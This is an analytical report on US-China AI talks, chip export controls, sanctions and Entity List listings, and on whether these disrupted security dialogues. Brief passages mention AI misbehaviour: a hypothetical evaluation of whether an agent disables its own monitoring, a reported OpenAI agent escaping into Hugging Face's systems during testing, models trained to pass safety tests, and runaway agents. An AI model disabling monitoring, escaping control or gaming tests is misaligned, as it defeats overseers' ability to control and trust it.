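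BIS will judge these licence applications case by case, a softer standard than the presumption of denial in its 2022 rule. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese retailer can therefore keep renting foreign computing power to suggest products, but its supplier may need a licence if the retailer wants to train a large language model.

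A separate requirement applies to shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers in these countries will divert chips. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. BIS also warned that governments tolerating evasion of the rule could face import restrictions or a worse status under US export controls. Foreign firms involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List.

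The rule also tightened controls on chip manufacturing. A factory making an advanced chip for a designer that lacks US approval must presume that the chip falls under the controls, unless it can show otherwise. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption. This gives Washington more oversight of companies that cannot buy the best American chips and instead design their own and have them made elsewhere.

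The rule formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 and which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS had never enforced that rule and had announced in May 2025 that it would drop it. So the law's formal reach narrowed in some places while the restrictions companies actually face grew.

BIS justified the rule by citing some of the same dangers that the dialogue covers. It wrote that rented chips could train models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage and disrupt computer networks. Bessent wanted to talk to China about AI-enabled cyberattacks while his government tried to limit China's ability to build the models behind them. Those aims were compatible, but Chinese officials had to discuss the danger with a government that regarded Chinese companies as one source of it.

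Domestic politics may help explain why the rule appeared in the week of a summit. Morrison Foerster mentions global attention to the diversion of chips to China and predictions of intense congressional oversight. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule at once in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying America's best AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The administration was also dealing with allegations that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

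China responded on 17 November, hours before Trump was due in Shenzhen. Guo accused Washington of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said the restrictions went against what the two countries had agreed. The commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition", urged the Americans to settle differences through consultation, and warned of possible countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Neither ministry was reported to have threatened to cancel the leaders' meeting or the AI dialogue.

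### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. The tone was warm. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng. Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem".

Bessent described the main result on AI in a CNBC interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and counted this among the trip's major achievements. Reuters' report of the interview, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes no Chinese official. It remains unclear whether Beijing has confirmed the agreement in those terms.

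Some such agreement is plausible, since Xi had called for human control of AI in September and had agreed with Biden in 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear command. But the disagreement over the name "super intelligence" is a reason not to treat an American summary as a joint text.

Bessent's wording also varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should be launched without a human. These would be different commitments. A missile defence system that fires automatically might break a rule covering any decision, but would probably comply with one covering only the launch of major operations. "Involved" is also vague, since it includes an officer who approves a computer's recommendation after two seconds. The agreement would need a written text,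 and some description of the weapons it covers, before either military could tell whether the other was complying.

Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect this agreement. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. He also said remote access to chips "has been curtailed". This was compartmentalisation as the Americans understood it, agreeing on limits to military use while continuing to restrict the technology.

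### From the National Security Council to the Treasury

The NSC and the Chinese foreign ministry led the Geneva talks. Since then, the two governments have assigned AI to officials who rank much higher but have less to do with security.

The new setting has some practical advantages. He Lifeng and Bessent have to keep meeting over tariffs, and both governments want those meetings, so including AI in them makes the AI talks less likely to lapse as they did after Geneva. The two can also take a proposal directly to their leaders, which the mid-level officials in Geneva were less able to do.

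On the other hand, the dialogue now depends on the trade relationship. If the trade talks broke down, the AI talks could stop too, even if the two governments had no disagreement about AI safety. It is also easier to tie AI to trade when the same people discuss an incident hotline and negotiate tariffs and purchases. Bessent left chip controls out of the American proposal in September, but he cannot prevent He from raising them. There is no public evidence yet that either man has demanded a trade concession in return for progress on AI.

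The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes the export rules itself, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This makes the Treasury's position odder still, because Bessent's department was responsible for the talks with China and had also helped write the restriction that China condemned two days before the leaders met. In Geneva, Chhabra had held the same two roles at a lower level. Bessent had also spoken of disagreements between the Treasury and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over chip restrictions, though after Shenzhen he played them down and said that everyone was following Trump's instructions.

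The NSC therefore no longer publicly leads the talks, but it is still involved in the controls. This arrangement could be useful if its staff tell Bessent what they need to know from China about AI incidents. It could also leave the people who best understand military risks working mainly on the restrictions.

Neither government has publicly named a defence or intelligence official as a participant in the AI dialogue. A finance minister made the agreement on military decisions public, and the September work on military crisis communications is separate from the dialogue. On the available evidence, the dialogue has become a trade channel that handles some security questions, although officials from the NSC or the intelligence agencies may be advising Bessent or attending without being named.

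This arrangement will be hardest to maintain for the incident channel. Bessent can negotiate the channel, but a finance ministry is unlikely to be the first to detect a runaway agent in a power grid or a military network. Intelligence and cyber officials would have to recognise the attack, judge whether it came from a Chinese or an American system, and decide how much they could reveal without exposing their own methods. Their Chinese counterparts would have to do the same. Until both governments say who will staff the channel, it is hard to know whether an alert would reach someone who can act on it.

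### The November round and Miami

The next exchange in the dialogue was due in November, but it is unclear whether officials held it. EconoTimes still listed it as due on 17 November. A week later, after the leaders had met, a picture caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the next dialogue as set for that month. The caption referred to the September agreement, so it does not prove that the round had not taken place.

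The governments may have counted the Shenzhen summit itself as the AI talks. In September Bessent had said that senior officials would meet there to discuss AI, and he travelled with Trump. If the exchange took only a few minutes of an hour-long summit, it would meet the September deadline but leave little time for the comparison of testing methods he had promised. If officials held a longer working session, its results matter more than the leaders' general statement. Abiri's article suggests that such a session could usefully turn next to what developers must do before they release a system.

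Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Trade will probably dominate, because the tariff cuts still need final agreement and the trade truce runs only until 10 January. A broad G20 agreement on AI looks unlikely, because Washington has asked the group not to govern the technology, Stan reports, and Kratsios has rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". Any new commitment on AI is more likely to come from the two leaders' meeting. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

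## Do new controls stop scheduled talks?

If new controls stopped talks, the two governments would have cancelled or postponed meetings due soon afterwards. The table pairs each main American step from October 2022 to November 2026 with the next leaders', military or AI meeting that officials were planning at the time.

| Date | US step | Next planned meeting | Days between | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
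| 7 October 2022 | First rule on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Biden and Xi, Bali, 14 November 2022 | 38 | Held |
| 15 December 2022 | 36 organisations, mostly Chinese, added to the Entity List | Secretary of State Blinken in Beijing, 5 February 2023 | 52 | Postponed by the US over a balloon |
| 17 October 2023 | Tighter chip and equipment rules | Biden and Xi, Woodside, 15 November 2023 | 29 | Held |
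| 9 May 2024 | 37 Chinese organisations added to the Entity List | AI talks, Geneva, 14 May 2024 | 5 | Held |
| 11 November 2024 | Order to TSMC to stop supplying certain AI chips to Chinese customers | Biden and Xi, Lima, 16 November 2024 | 5 | Held |
| 2 December 2024 | Controls on advanced memory and more equipment; 140 additions to the Entity List | No leaders' or AI meeting planned | – | – |
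| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | No leaders' or AI meeting planned | – | – |
| 25 March 2025 | 80 additions to the Entity List, more than 50 of them Chinese | Military talks on safety at sea, Shanghai, 2 April 2025 | 8 | Held |
| 9 April 2025 | Licences required for Nvidia's H20 chip | No leaders' or AI meeting planned | – | – |
| 29 September 2025 | Entity List extended to firms at least half owned by listed ones | Trump and Xi, Busan, 30 October 2025 | 31 | Held, after Trump threatened to drop it |
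| 16 November 2026 | Rule on rented computing power | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | 3 | Held |

Most of these dates are when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a step. The order to TSMC came in a private letter, so its date is the day the company was to stop shipping, and the H20 date is the day officials told Nvidia. BIS dated its press release on the latest rule 15 November but filed the rule on the 16th. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the rule took effect at once, while Morrison Foerster gives 19 November.

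Seven of the eight planned meetings took place, and Washington postponed the eighth for a reason unrelated to chips. The meetings held soonest after a new restriction are the most informative, because anger at it would have been freshest. Five days before the Geneva talks, BIS listed 37 more Chinese organisations, 22 of them for work on quantum technology. The Chinese delegation still attended, and protested during the talks.

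Xi has done much the same, raising his objections at meetings with Biden rather than staying away. At Bali he told Biden that a technology war went against the principles of a market economy, and at Woodside he complained about export controls, investment screening and sanctions.

Chinese officials followed this routine again in the weeks before Shenzhen. On 20 October 2026 the commerce ministry denounced US sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged trade-secret theft and a US order barring civilian federal agencies from using Chinese AI. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that the ministry demanded that Washington revoke the measures and, in the same statement, asked it to "make good use of" the AI dialogue. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reported that the Chinese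 side expressed "serious concern" about recent restrictions when He Lifeng and Bessent spoke by video on 6 November. The two countries' new Board of Trade first met a week later.

Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official now at a Beijing think tank, gave a simple explanation in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026): "The Chinese see these noises as a natural part of the relationship."

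### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. The chip controls had been in force for 25 months, and TSMC had stopped the shipments covered by the new order that week. Xi complained about technology restrictions there too, saying that "small yard, high fences" was no way for a major country to behave. He was mocking the Biden administration's description of its policy of guarding a few technologies very tightly.

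At the same meeting, the two leaders made their first joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons. Both governments published the two-sentence statement in almost identical words. The leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The Lima text is narrower than the usual summary, that the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. It covers the decision to use a weapon but not the systems that inform the decision, such as software that detects missile launches in satellite data. The United States had gone further in its nuclear policy of October 2022, when it promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. Under the Lima text, a leader who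 ordered a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would still have exercised human control.

The statement also does not define human control or provide a way to check whether either country complies. The United States gave up nothing by agreeing to it, since American officials had publicly urged China and Russia that May to make the same pledge. China probably gave up little, because no government is known to want a machine to start a nuclear war without human approval.

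Even so, China had not been willing to say this jointly before. Press reports ahead of the 2023 Woodside summit had predicted a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, but the leaders agreed there only to hold talks. The Geneva meeting took place between that summit and the Lima statement, and a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing a later agreement. If that agreement was the Lima statement, the meeting that disappointed the Americans did have some result, and the protest over chips did not prevent it.

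Sixteen days after the Lima meeting, BIS issued its December 2024 package of export controls, the largest of the Biden years. China responded the next day by banning sales of certain minerals to the United States. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement.

The controls did not prevent the Lima statement, an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. But two hostile governments could make that agreement without trusting each other or sharing any technical information. Exchanging methods for testing models would require more of both, so the Lima statement is weak evidence that the two governments could do so under the controls.

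### Three channels that did close

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. China claims the island as its territory and treats visits by senior American politicians as support for Taiwan's independence. On 5 August the Chinese foreign ministry cancelled calls between theatre commanders, annual talks on defence policy, and military meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and narcotics.

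Biden and Xi agreed to restore the contacts only at Woodside, 15 months later. The defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 and the talks on safety at sea in April, but the theatre commanders did not speak until September.

The United States closed the next channel. In late January 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted over Alaska and then the continental United States. China said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course, and American officials said it was a spy balloon. On 3 February, hours before Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to leave for Beijing, he postponed the trip, which he made in June. Such a visit is a security channel only in a loose sense, but the episode also closed a military one. After an American fighter shot down the balloon on 4 February, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and the Chinese refused the call.

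On 17 July 2024, China said it had suspended discussions about a new round of talks on arms control and nuclear non-proliferation. It blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan. A month earlier, the State Department had approved the sale of about $360 million of attack drones to the island.

The arms control channel is the clearest evidence that chip controls do not close security talks. American and Chinese officials opened it in Washington on 6 November 2023, 20 days after BIS tightened the chip rules, with their first arms control talks in nearly five years. The channel closed eight months later over Taiwan.

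### Why Taiwan and not chips?

Both Chinese closures concerned Taiwan, and the American one concerned an intrusion into American airspace. All three were disputes about territory, and they centred on events that the public could see and that a government could not ignore without looking weak. A chip rule, by contrast, consists of many pages of technical definitions, takes effect over months and hurts companies first.

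The difference is partly due to how Beijing ranks its grievances. In Lima, Xi listed four red lines for the United States: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. Chip controls clearly affect the fourth. But China has enforced the Taiwan line by shutting military channels, while it has answered chip controls mainly with restrictions of its own. It can respond to those controls in kind by limiting exports of minerals that American factories need. It had no equivalent response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, because no Chinese politician could cause similar alarm by visiting US territory. Suspending military talks was one of the few responses available short of force, and American commanders wanted those talks.

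China also has more to gain by attending when the dispute is about chips. A president can relax export controls, as Trump did for the H20 and the H200, so a summit gives China a chance to ask for relief. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, who said officials in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions inside the administration. She thinks this gives them a reason to protect their relationship with Trump, whom she called "Xi's best option". If she is right, a new control makes the next meeting more valuable to China.

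China's stated reason for stopping the arms control talks in July 2024, US arms sales to Taiwan, may not have been its real one. American officials had already complained that China was not responding to the proposals they made at the first round. If Beijing was already losing interest, the sales gave it a respectable reason to stop. Resentment over chip controls could also have made China more willing to stop the talks. The timing doesn't rule this out, but there is no direct evidence for it.

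American sanctions on China's defence minister blocked a meeting in 2023, but unlike export controls, they targeted someone who would have attended it.

### How much can eleven rows prove?

The record covers only seven meetings, all of which went ahead. If each new control had a one-in-five chance of stopping the next meeting, all seven would still go ahead about 21 per cent of the time (0.8 to the seventh power), so this result would not be surprising. If the chance were one in two, all seven would go ahead less than 1 per cent of the time. The record is therefore strong evidence that controls do not usually stop meetings, but weak evidence that they never would. Even this slightly overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the meetings as independent, although the same few people decided about several of them.

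Five of the seven were also leaders' meetings, and all five took place around a G20 or Asia-Pacific summit that both presidents had other reasons to attend. Xi was the host at Shenzhen, so refusing to see Trump there would have spoiled China's own event. Only the Geneva AI talks and the Shanghai military talks were lower-level meetings, and two cases are too few to support much of a conclusion about such meetings.

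When BIS issued the first chip rule in October 2022, China had already cancelled the regular military talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so this case cannot show whether the rule would have stopped them. The two defence ministers did meet in Cambodia that November, which suggests that the new controls had not made matters worse.

Another difficulty is that officials choose when to issue controls. If they hold back the ones most likely to wreck a meeting, only the safer ones will appear just before one. Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. On 16 November 2026, ABC News reported, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The December 2024 package may be another example, since it came out after Biden's last meeting with Xi. If so,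 controls and talks do interfere with each other, but it is the controls that get delayed.

Beijing often confirms a leaders' meeting only days beforehand, and it had still not confirmed the Shenzhen meeting three days before it was due. A count of cancellations would miss any meeting that China quietly dropped before confirming it.

### Damage without a cancellation

A meeting can go ahead but achieve less than it otherwise would have. For example, the governments might send junior delegations, agree to a thin agenda or schedule no further rounds.

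Far more senior people led the talks in 2026 than at Geneva, even though the controls were broader by then, so the rank of the delegates does not suggest that the controls hindered the talks. Rank is an imperfect measure, though, because neither He nor Bessent is an expert on AI, and a government that wanted to withhold technical detail could send a senior official who did not know any.

The effect of new controls on agendas is harder to judge. Trump told NBC after Shenzhen that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but said that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That is not much detail, but the leaders had only an hour to cover everything, including farm exports and Iran, and might have been just as vague without a new chip rule. AsiaOne noted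 that the Chinese readout left out chip controls. The readout also left out rare earths, the trade truce and two Americans detained in China, so the omission seems to reflect a general wish to avoid mentioning disputes.

Shen described a subtler problem. The Chinese have learned not to carry out their side of a bargain all at once, he said, and "they'll do it step by step". Holding something back gives them leverage if Washington becomes tougher. Shen was speaking of promises in general, but China's purchases of American farm goods fit the description. China was on course to meet its 2026 soybean target but had delivered only a fraction of the rest. If Beijing treated the AI dialogue the same way, it might attend every round but share its information on incidents and testing very slowly, which people outside the talks could not easily distinguish from ordinary caution.

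The largest gap in the record is probably the rounds that never took place. Three of the eleven steps came when officials had no leaders' or AI meeting planned, so there was nothing to cancel. This test would not count the two-year break after Geneva as a failure, although the break did more harm to contact on AI than any of the three closures. The controls were at most partly to blame for that break.

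### Should Washington pause before talks?

In September 2026, the Chinese scholar Xiao, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao (2026) argued that the main obstacles to cooperation on AI were political, since experts were already discussing many of the technical questions in Track II meetings. The article recommends modest steps: avoiding further "sanctions or technology restrictions immediately preceding a dialogue", talking less about rivalry, and making more room for technical exchange.

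Xiao's request concerns timing and could apply to both governments. It does not ask the United States to lift any control or stop adding new ones. The article treats the problem as a cycle of reciprocal actions. Its American examples include limits on Chinese humanoid robots. Its Chinese example is an official warning about what China's vulnerability database called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. After the warning, the technology company Alibaba banned the model internally. Xiao also criticised Beijing for failing to set out what it wanted from the dialogue.

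Ten weeks later the United States introduced its rule on rented computing power, against Xiao's advice, and the Shenzhen meeting still went ahead. The pause seems unnecessary for making sure that talks take place.

But Xiao's argument was about "meaningful progress", which requires more than attendance. The nearest comparison is between the September and November meetings. In September, when no new chip rule had just been issued, the two governments published nearly matching accounts of what they had agreed. In November, right after a major rule, only the Americans described the understanding on military AI. This fits Xiao's prediction, but it also fits the ordinary course of negotiations, in which the easy agreements come first. In the trade talks, for example, Even Rogers Pay of the consultancy Trivium China told AsiaOne that the "low-hanging fruits have been harvested" after a year. One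 pair of meetings is not enough evidence to separate the two explanations.

The September dialogue also followed threats and demands. Over the summer, Bessent had talked of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 30 August an account linked to China's state broadcaster said the United States must prove its AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks. The dialogue opened three weeks later without any public sign that Washington had met this condition. If threats and demands did little harm in September, it is hard to be confident that a quieter week would have improved November much.

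A pause would also be awkward to operate because the two governments meet so often. In late 2026, a quiet period of 30 days before each important meeting would have run from 21 August until the White House summit on 24 September, and then without a break from 20 October until the leaders met in Miami in mid-December. BIS would have had less than four weeks in nearly four months to issue anything. A shorter period of perhaps a week would be more practical but would build less trust, since Chinese officials would expect the next rule as soon as the meeting ended.

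Buyers could also exploit a known pause. Chinese companies that expected a restriction after a summit would have a reason to order chips or sign contracts for computing power beforehand. The administration can promise restraint only for itself. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status, and a House committee called for limits on investment in China's aerospace sector.

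The Treasury, which helped write the November rule, could nevertheless have delayed it. It evidently thought the timing would not prevent the meeting, and it was right. The pressure to act quickly after the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive was domestic, and a delay of a few days would probably have done little for American security. It might have earned some goodwill, though nobody can say how much.

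Advance notice would be easier to give than a pause. In autumn 2023, according to press reports, American officials told Beijing that an update to the chip rules was coming, to avoid surprising it while they were trying to repair relations. The Woodside summit and the first arms control talks followed within a month. By giving notice, a government can show the other side that the timing is not meant as an insult and still act when it thinks it must. Notice carries the same risk of hoarding as a pause, so it would have to come late or leave out the details.

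Trump and Xi's December meeting in Miami will be another case. According to AsiaOne, the administration is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models, and it could issue the rule before or after the meeting.

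## What happens when the other side's officials and laboratories are sanctioned?

Chip rules don't stop Chinese officials from attending meetings, but sanctions and Entity List entries name particular people and organisations that Washington may later need to talk to. In 2023 it needed to talk to China's defence minister, whom it had already sanctioned. The same could happen with AI, because one of China's leading developers has been on the Entity List since January 2025.

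### The defence minister

In 2018 General Li Shangfu ran the department that buys equipment for the Chinese military. The department had bought Su-35 fighters and S-400 air-defence missiles from Russia, and a US law penalises significant purchases from Russia's defence sector. The US State Department's *Notice of Department of State Sanctions Actions* (2018) barred US agencies from licensing exports to the department. It also froze any property Li had in the United States, cut him off from payments and currency dealings under US jurisdiction, and denied him a visa. Its only stated reason for including him was that he was the department's "principal executive officer".

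Li became defence minister in March 2023. That May, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin proposed meeting him at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. China declined, having demanded that the United States lift the sanctions first, Bloomberg reported. It thus made talks conditional on lifting the sanctions, which it did not do over chips at Geneva. Li and Austin shook hands at the opening dinner but held no talks. Chinese officers confirmed that the sanctions were a reason, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese, US defence chiefs are in Singapore for Shangri-La Dialogue*.

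American officials replied that the sanctions did not prevent Li from holding official meetings with them, VOA's *State Department Clarifies* reported. They were right about the law, since nothing in the 2018 notice stops an American official from talking to Li in Singapore. They also doubted that the sanctions were the real obstacle. Defense News reported the Pentagon's complaint that China had refused or ignored more than a dozen requests for contact since 2021, two years before Li took office. Drew Thompson, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, made a similar point in the South China Morning Post's *Are US sanctions on China’s new defence chief the real barrier*. China had also declined proposals to meet Li's predecessor, Wei Fenghe, who was not under sanctions.

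The Chinese argument was about status more than law. Zhou (2023), a retired Chinese senior colonel, argued in *Why the US must revoke sanctions on China’s defence minister* that the sanctions were themselves a precondition and soured the atmosphere before talks could start. During a five-year term, Li would be unable to visit the United States and would not invite his American counterpart to China, and Zhou expected few exchanges at lower levels as a result. He thought Biden could revoke the sanctions easily enough but would not want to look weak before the 2024 election.

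Biden said after a summit in Hiroshima that May that lifting the sanctions was "under discussion". The State Department promptly said it was not considering this, The Japan Times (2023) reported. The retraction probably made things worse, because if Li had met Austin two weeks later, he would have seemed to accept Washington's recent public refusal.

Neither side gave way. China dismissed Li in October 2023, after two months out of public view, and the following month Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restore military contacts. Dong Jun, an admiral who was not under US sanctions, became defense minister in December. Austin met him in Singapore on 31 May 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Meeting* (2024).

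China had cancelled the regular military talks in a dispute over Taiwan seven months before Li took office, so the sanctions did not start the break, but they may well have prolonged it. Levine and Stephenson (2023), of the United States Institute of Peace, noted that Austin had spent over an hour with Wei at the same conference in 2022, and that the military impasse of 2023 continued while other high-level talks resumed. Blinken visited Beijing that June, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen followed in July. China may simply have been more reluctant to restore military contacts than other ones, as the Pentagon suspected. But as long as Li was minister, the sanctions gave Beijing a respectable reason to refuse, and Washington had ruled out lifting them.

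### Two laboratories on the Entity List

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, is a Beijing company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University. BIS announced Zhipu's listing on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) names ten Zhipu companies separately, because a listing did not then automatically cover subsidiaries. It explains the decision in one sentence, which states that the companies advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It does not mention a weapon, a contract or a military customer.

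On 25 March 2025, the Trump administration added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, to its export control list. BAAI was one of 80 organisations named in BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). The US accused Chinese firms in that round of seeking US know-how for military use, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. BAAI said the decision had no factual basis.

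Zhipu and BAAI had both been unusually active in international safety work. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish how they would assess severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks within limits. Two months earlier, BAAI had helped host a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reported that, after its listing, BAAI cited its part in such dialogues and said that its research was open to the public.

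A laboratory can sign safety pledges and also work for an army, so this record doesn't disprove the military charge. But it made the two organisations natural partners for American safety researchers, and several observers expected the listings to harm cooperation. Two days after the first announcement, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted damage to joint work. The Wire China (2025) said that blacklisting BAAI would make it harder for countries to work together on AI risks. In Global Times' *Ministries criticize US blacklisting of Chinese entities*, a Chinese government spokesperson complained that the March listings did not help create an atmosphere for dialogue.

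No public evidence shows that either listing cancelled a later safety meeting or kept a delegate away. That is only mildly reassuring, because a decision not to invite someone leaves no public trace. Zhipu said in a statement, which Geopolitechs reproduced, that it would continue to take part in "the global AI arena" under the highest safety standards. In September 2026 Xiao named the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the series to which the Beijing meeting belonged, among the forums still discussing technical risks. The same article says, without blaming the Entity List in particular, that opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to meet have become increasingly limited, and that experts need to be able to talk without fearing trouble over travel or for their employers.

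There is better evidence that concern for relations with Beijing has held back listings. The interagency committee that decides on entries approved DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, for the list in 2025. According to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, the administration was still holding back that entry and more than 100 others in June 2026 to avoid raising tensions. Chinese experts called this "a positive signal" in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The delay leaves DeepSeek easier for Americans to work with than Z.ai, even though the committee approved both for the list.

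### What Americans may share with a listed laboratory

The listings of Zhipu and BAAI cover technology and software as well as physical goods. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, define technology as information needed for purposes such as developing, producing or using an item. An engineer can export it by email, in conversation or by letting a foreign visitor look at a screen. An American needs a licence to share technology with Zhipu even if it is too ordinary to appear on any control list, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

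The regulations have large exemptions. They do not cover published information, including anything freely available online or presented at an open conference. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists would normally publish and have not agreed to keep secret. An author may send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign co-author or reviewer if the aim is to publish it. Much of what officials would discuss, such as when a government should report an accident, is not technology.

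BIS created a further exception for technical standards in 2020, after American companies became unsure what they could say in standards bodies that included Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company on the Entity List. In 2022 it extended the exception to other organisations on the list. Companies may now share some less sensitive technology and software with them while drafting a standard meant for publication. A private exchange between two laboratories or a government dialogue would not qualify.

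The Huawei listing had already led the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, to do more than the law required. In May 2019 it stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

Company lawyers have good reason to be this cautious. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can impose civil fines without proving intent. A company loses very little that it can measure if its lawyer wrongly forbids a conversation about safety, but it may face an investigation if the lawyer wrongly allows one. The lawyer also does not represent the people who would benefit from the conversation, including everyone at risk from an unsafe model.

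### Sharing a test with Z.ai

Suppose an evaluation company in California has built a test of whether an AI agent will disable its own monitoring when that helps it finish a task. The company has published a paper about the method but kept its scoring software and 500 test scenarios private, because developers could train their models on published scenarios to pass the test without making the models safer. Z.ai asks for the test so it can examine its next model before release.

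The company can send the paper without a licence and discuss its contents. It can also download one of Z.ai's open models, run the test itself and publish the results. Z.ai can send its own findings, since the Entity List restricts only what goes to a listed organisation. Xiao describes a case of help from Z.ai, in which one of its open models helped contain an OpenAI agent that had escaped into Hugging Face's systems during testing.

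The software and the 500 scenarios are harder to share because they are unpublished. The company probably needs a licence to send them, and BIS would presume denial. The company could avoid the problem by publishing everything, but that would ruin the test. The law therefore restricts new tests, from which Z.ai would learn more, more tightly than old public ones that models may already have learned to pass.

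If DeepSeek made the same request, the company could usually send it ordinary test software without a licence, unless the company knew of a military or other prohibited use. The treatment differs because DeepSeek's listing is still on hold, although sharing the test would be about as dangerous. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen more infectious would be harder to share with either, because the correct answers might be controlled technology.

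The two teams could still meet in Singapore. But if a Z.ai engineer asks why the published method missed a certain failure, a full answer might mean describing one of the private scenarios, and saying it aloud counts as an export. The American company's lawyer could approve a script limited to the paper or insist on attending, but it would be easier to advise the team not to go.

### The distillation accusations

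In September 2026 three US agencies accused Z.ai and five other Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is common and legitimate, and companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The American complaint is that the Chinese companies used it on a vast scale, in breach of the terms of service, on models they were not supposed to have access to.

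NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies used middlemen known as "transfer stations" to get round bans on Chinese users, and shared premium subscriptions between teams to save money. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. They considered distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it was done "likely with Chinese government awareness".

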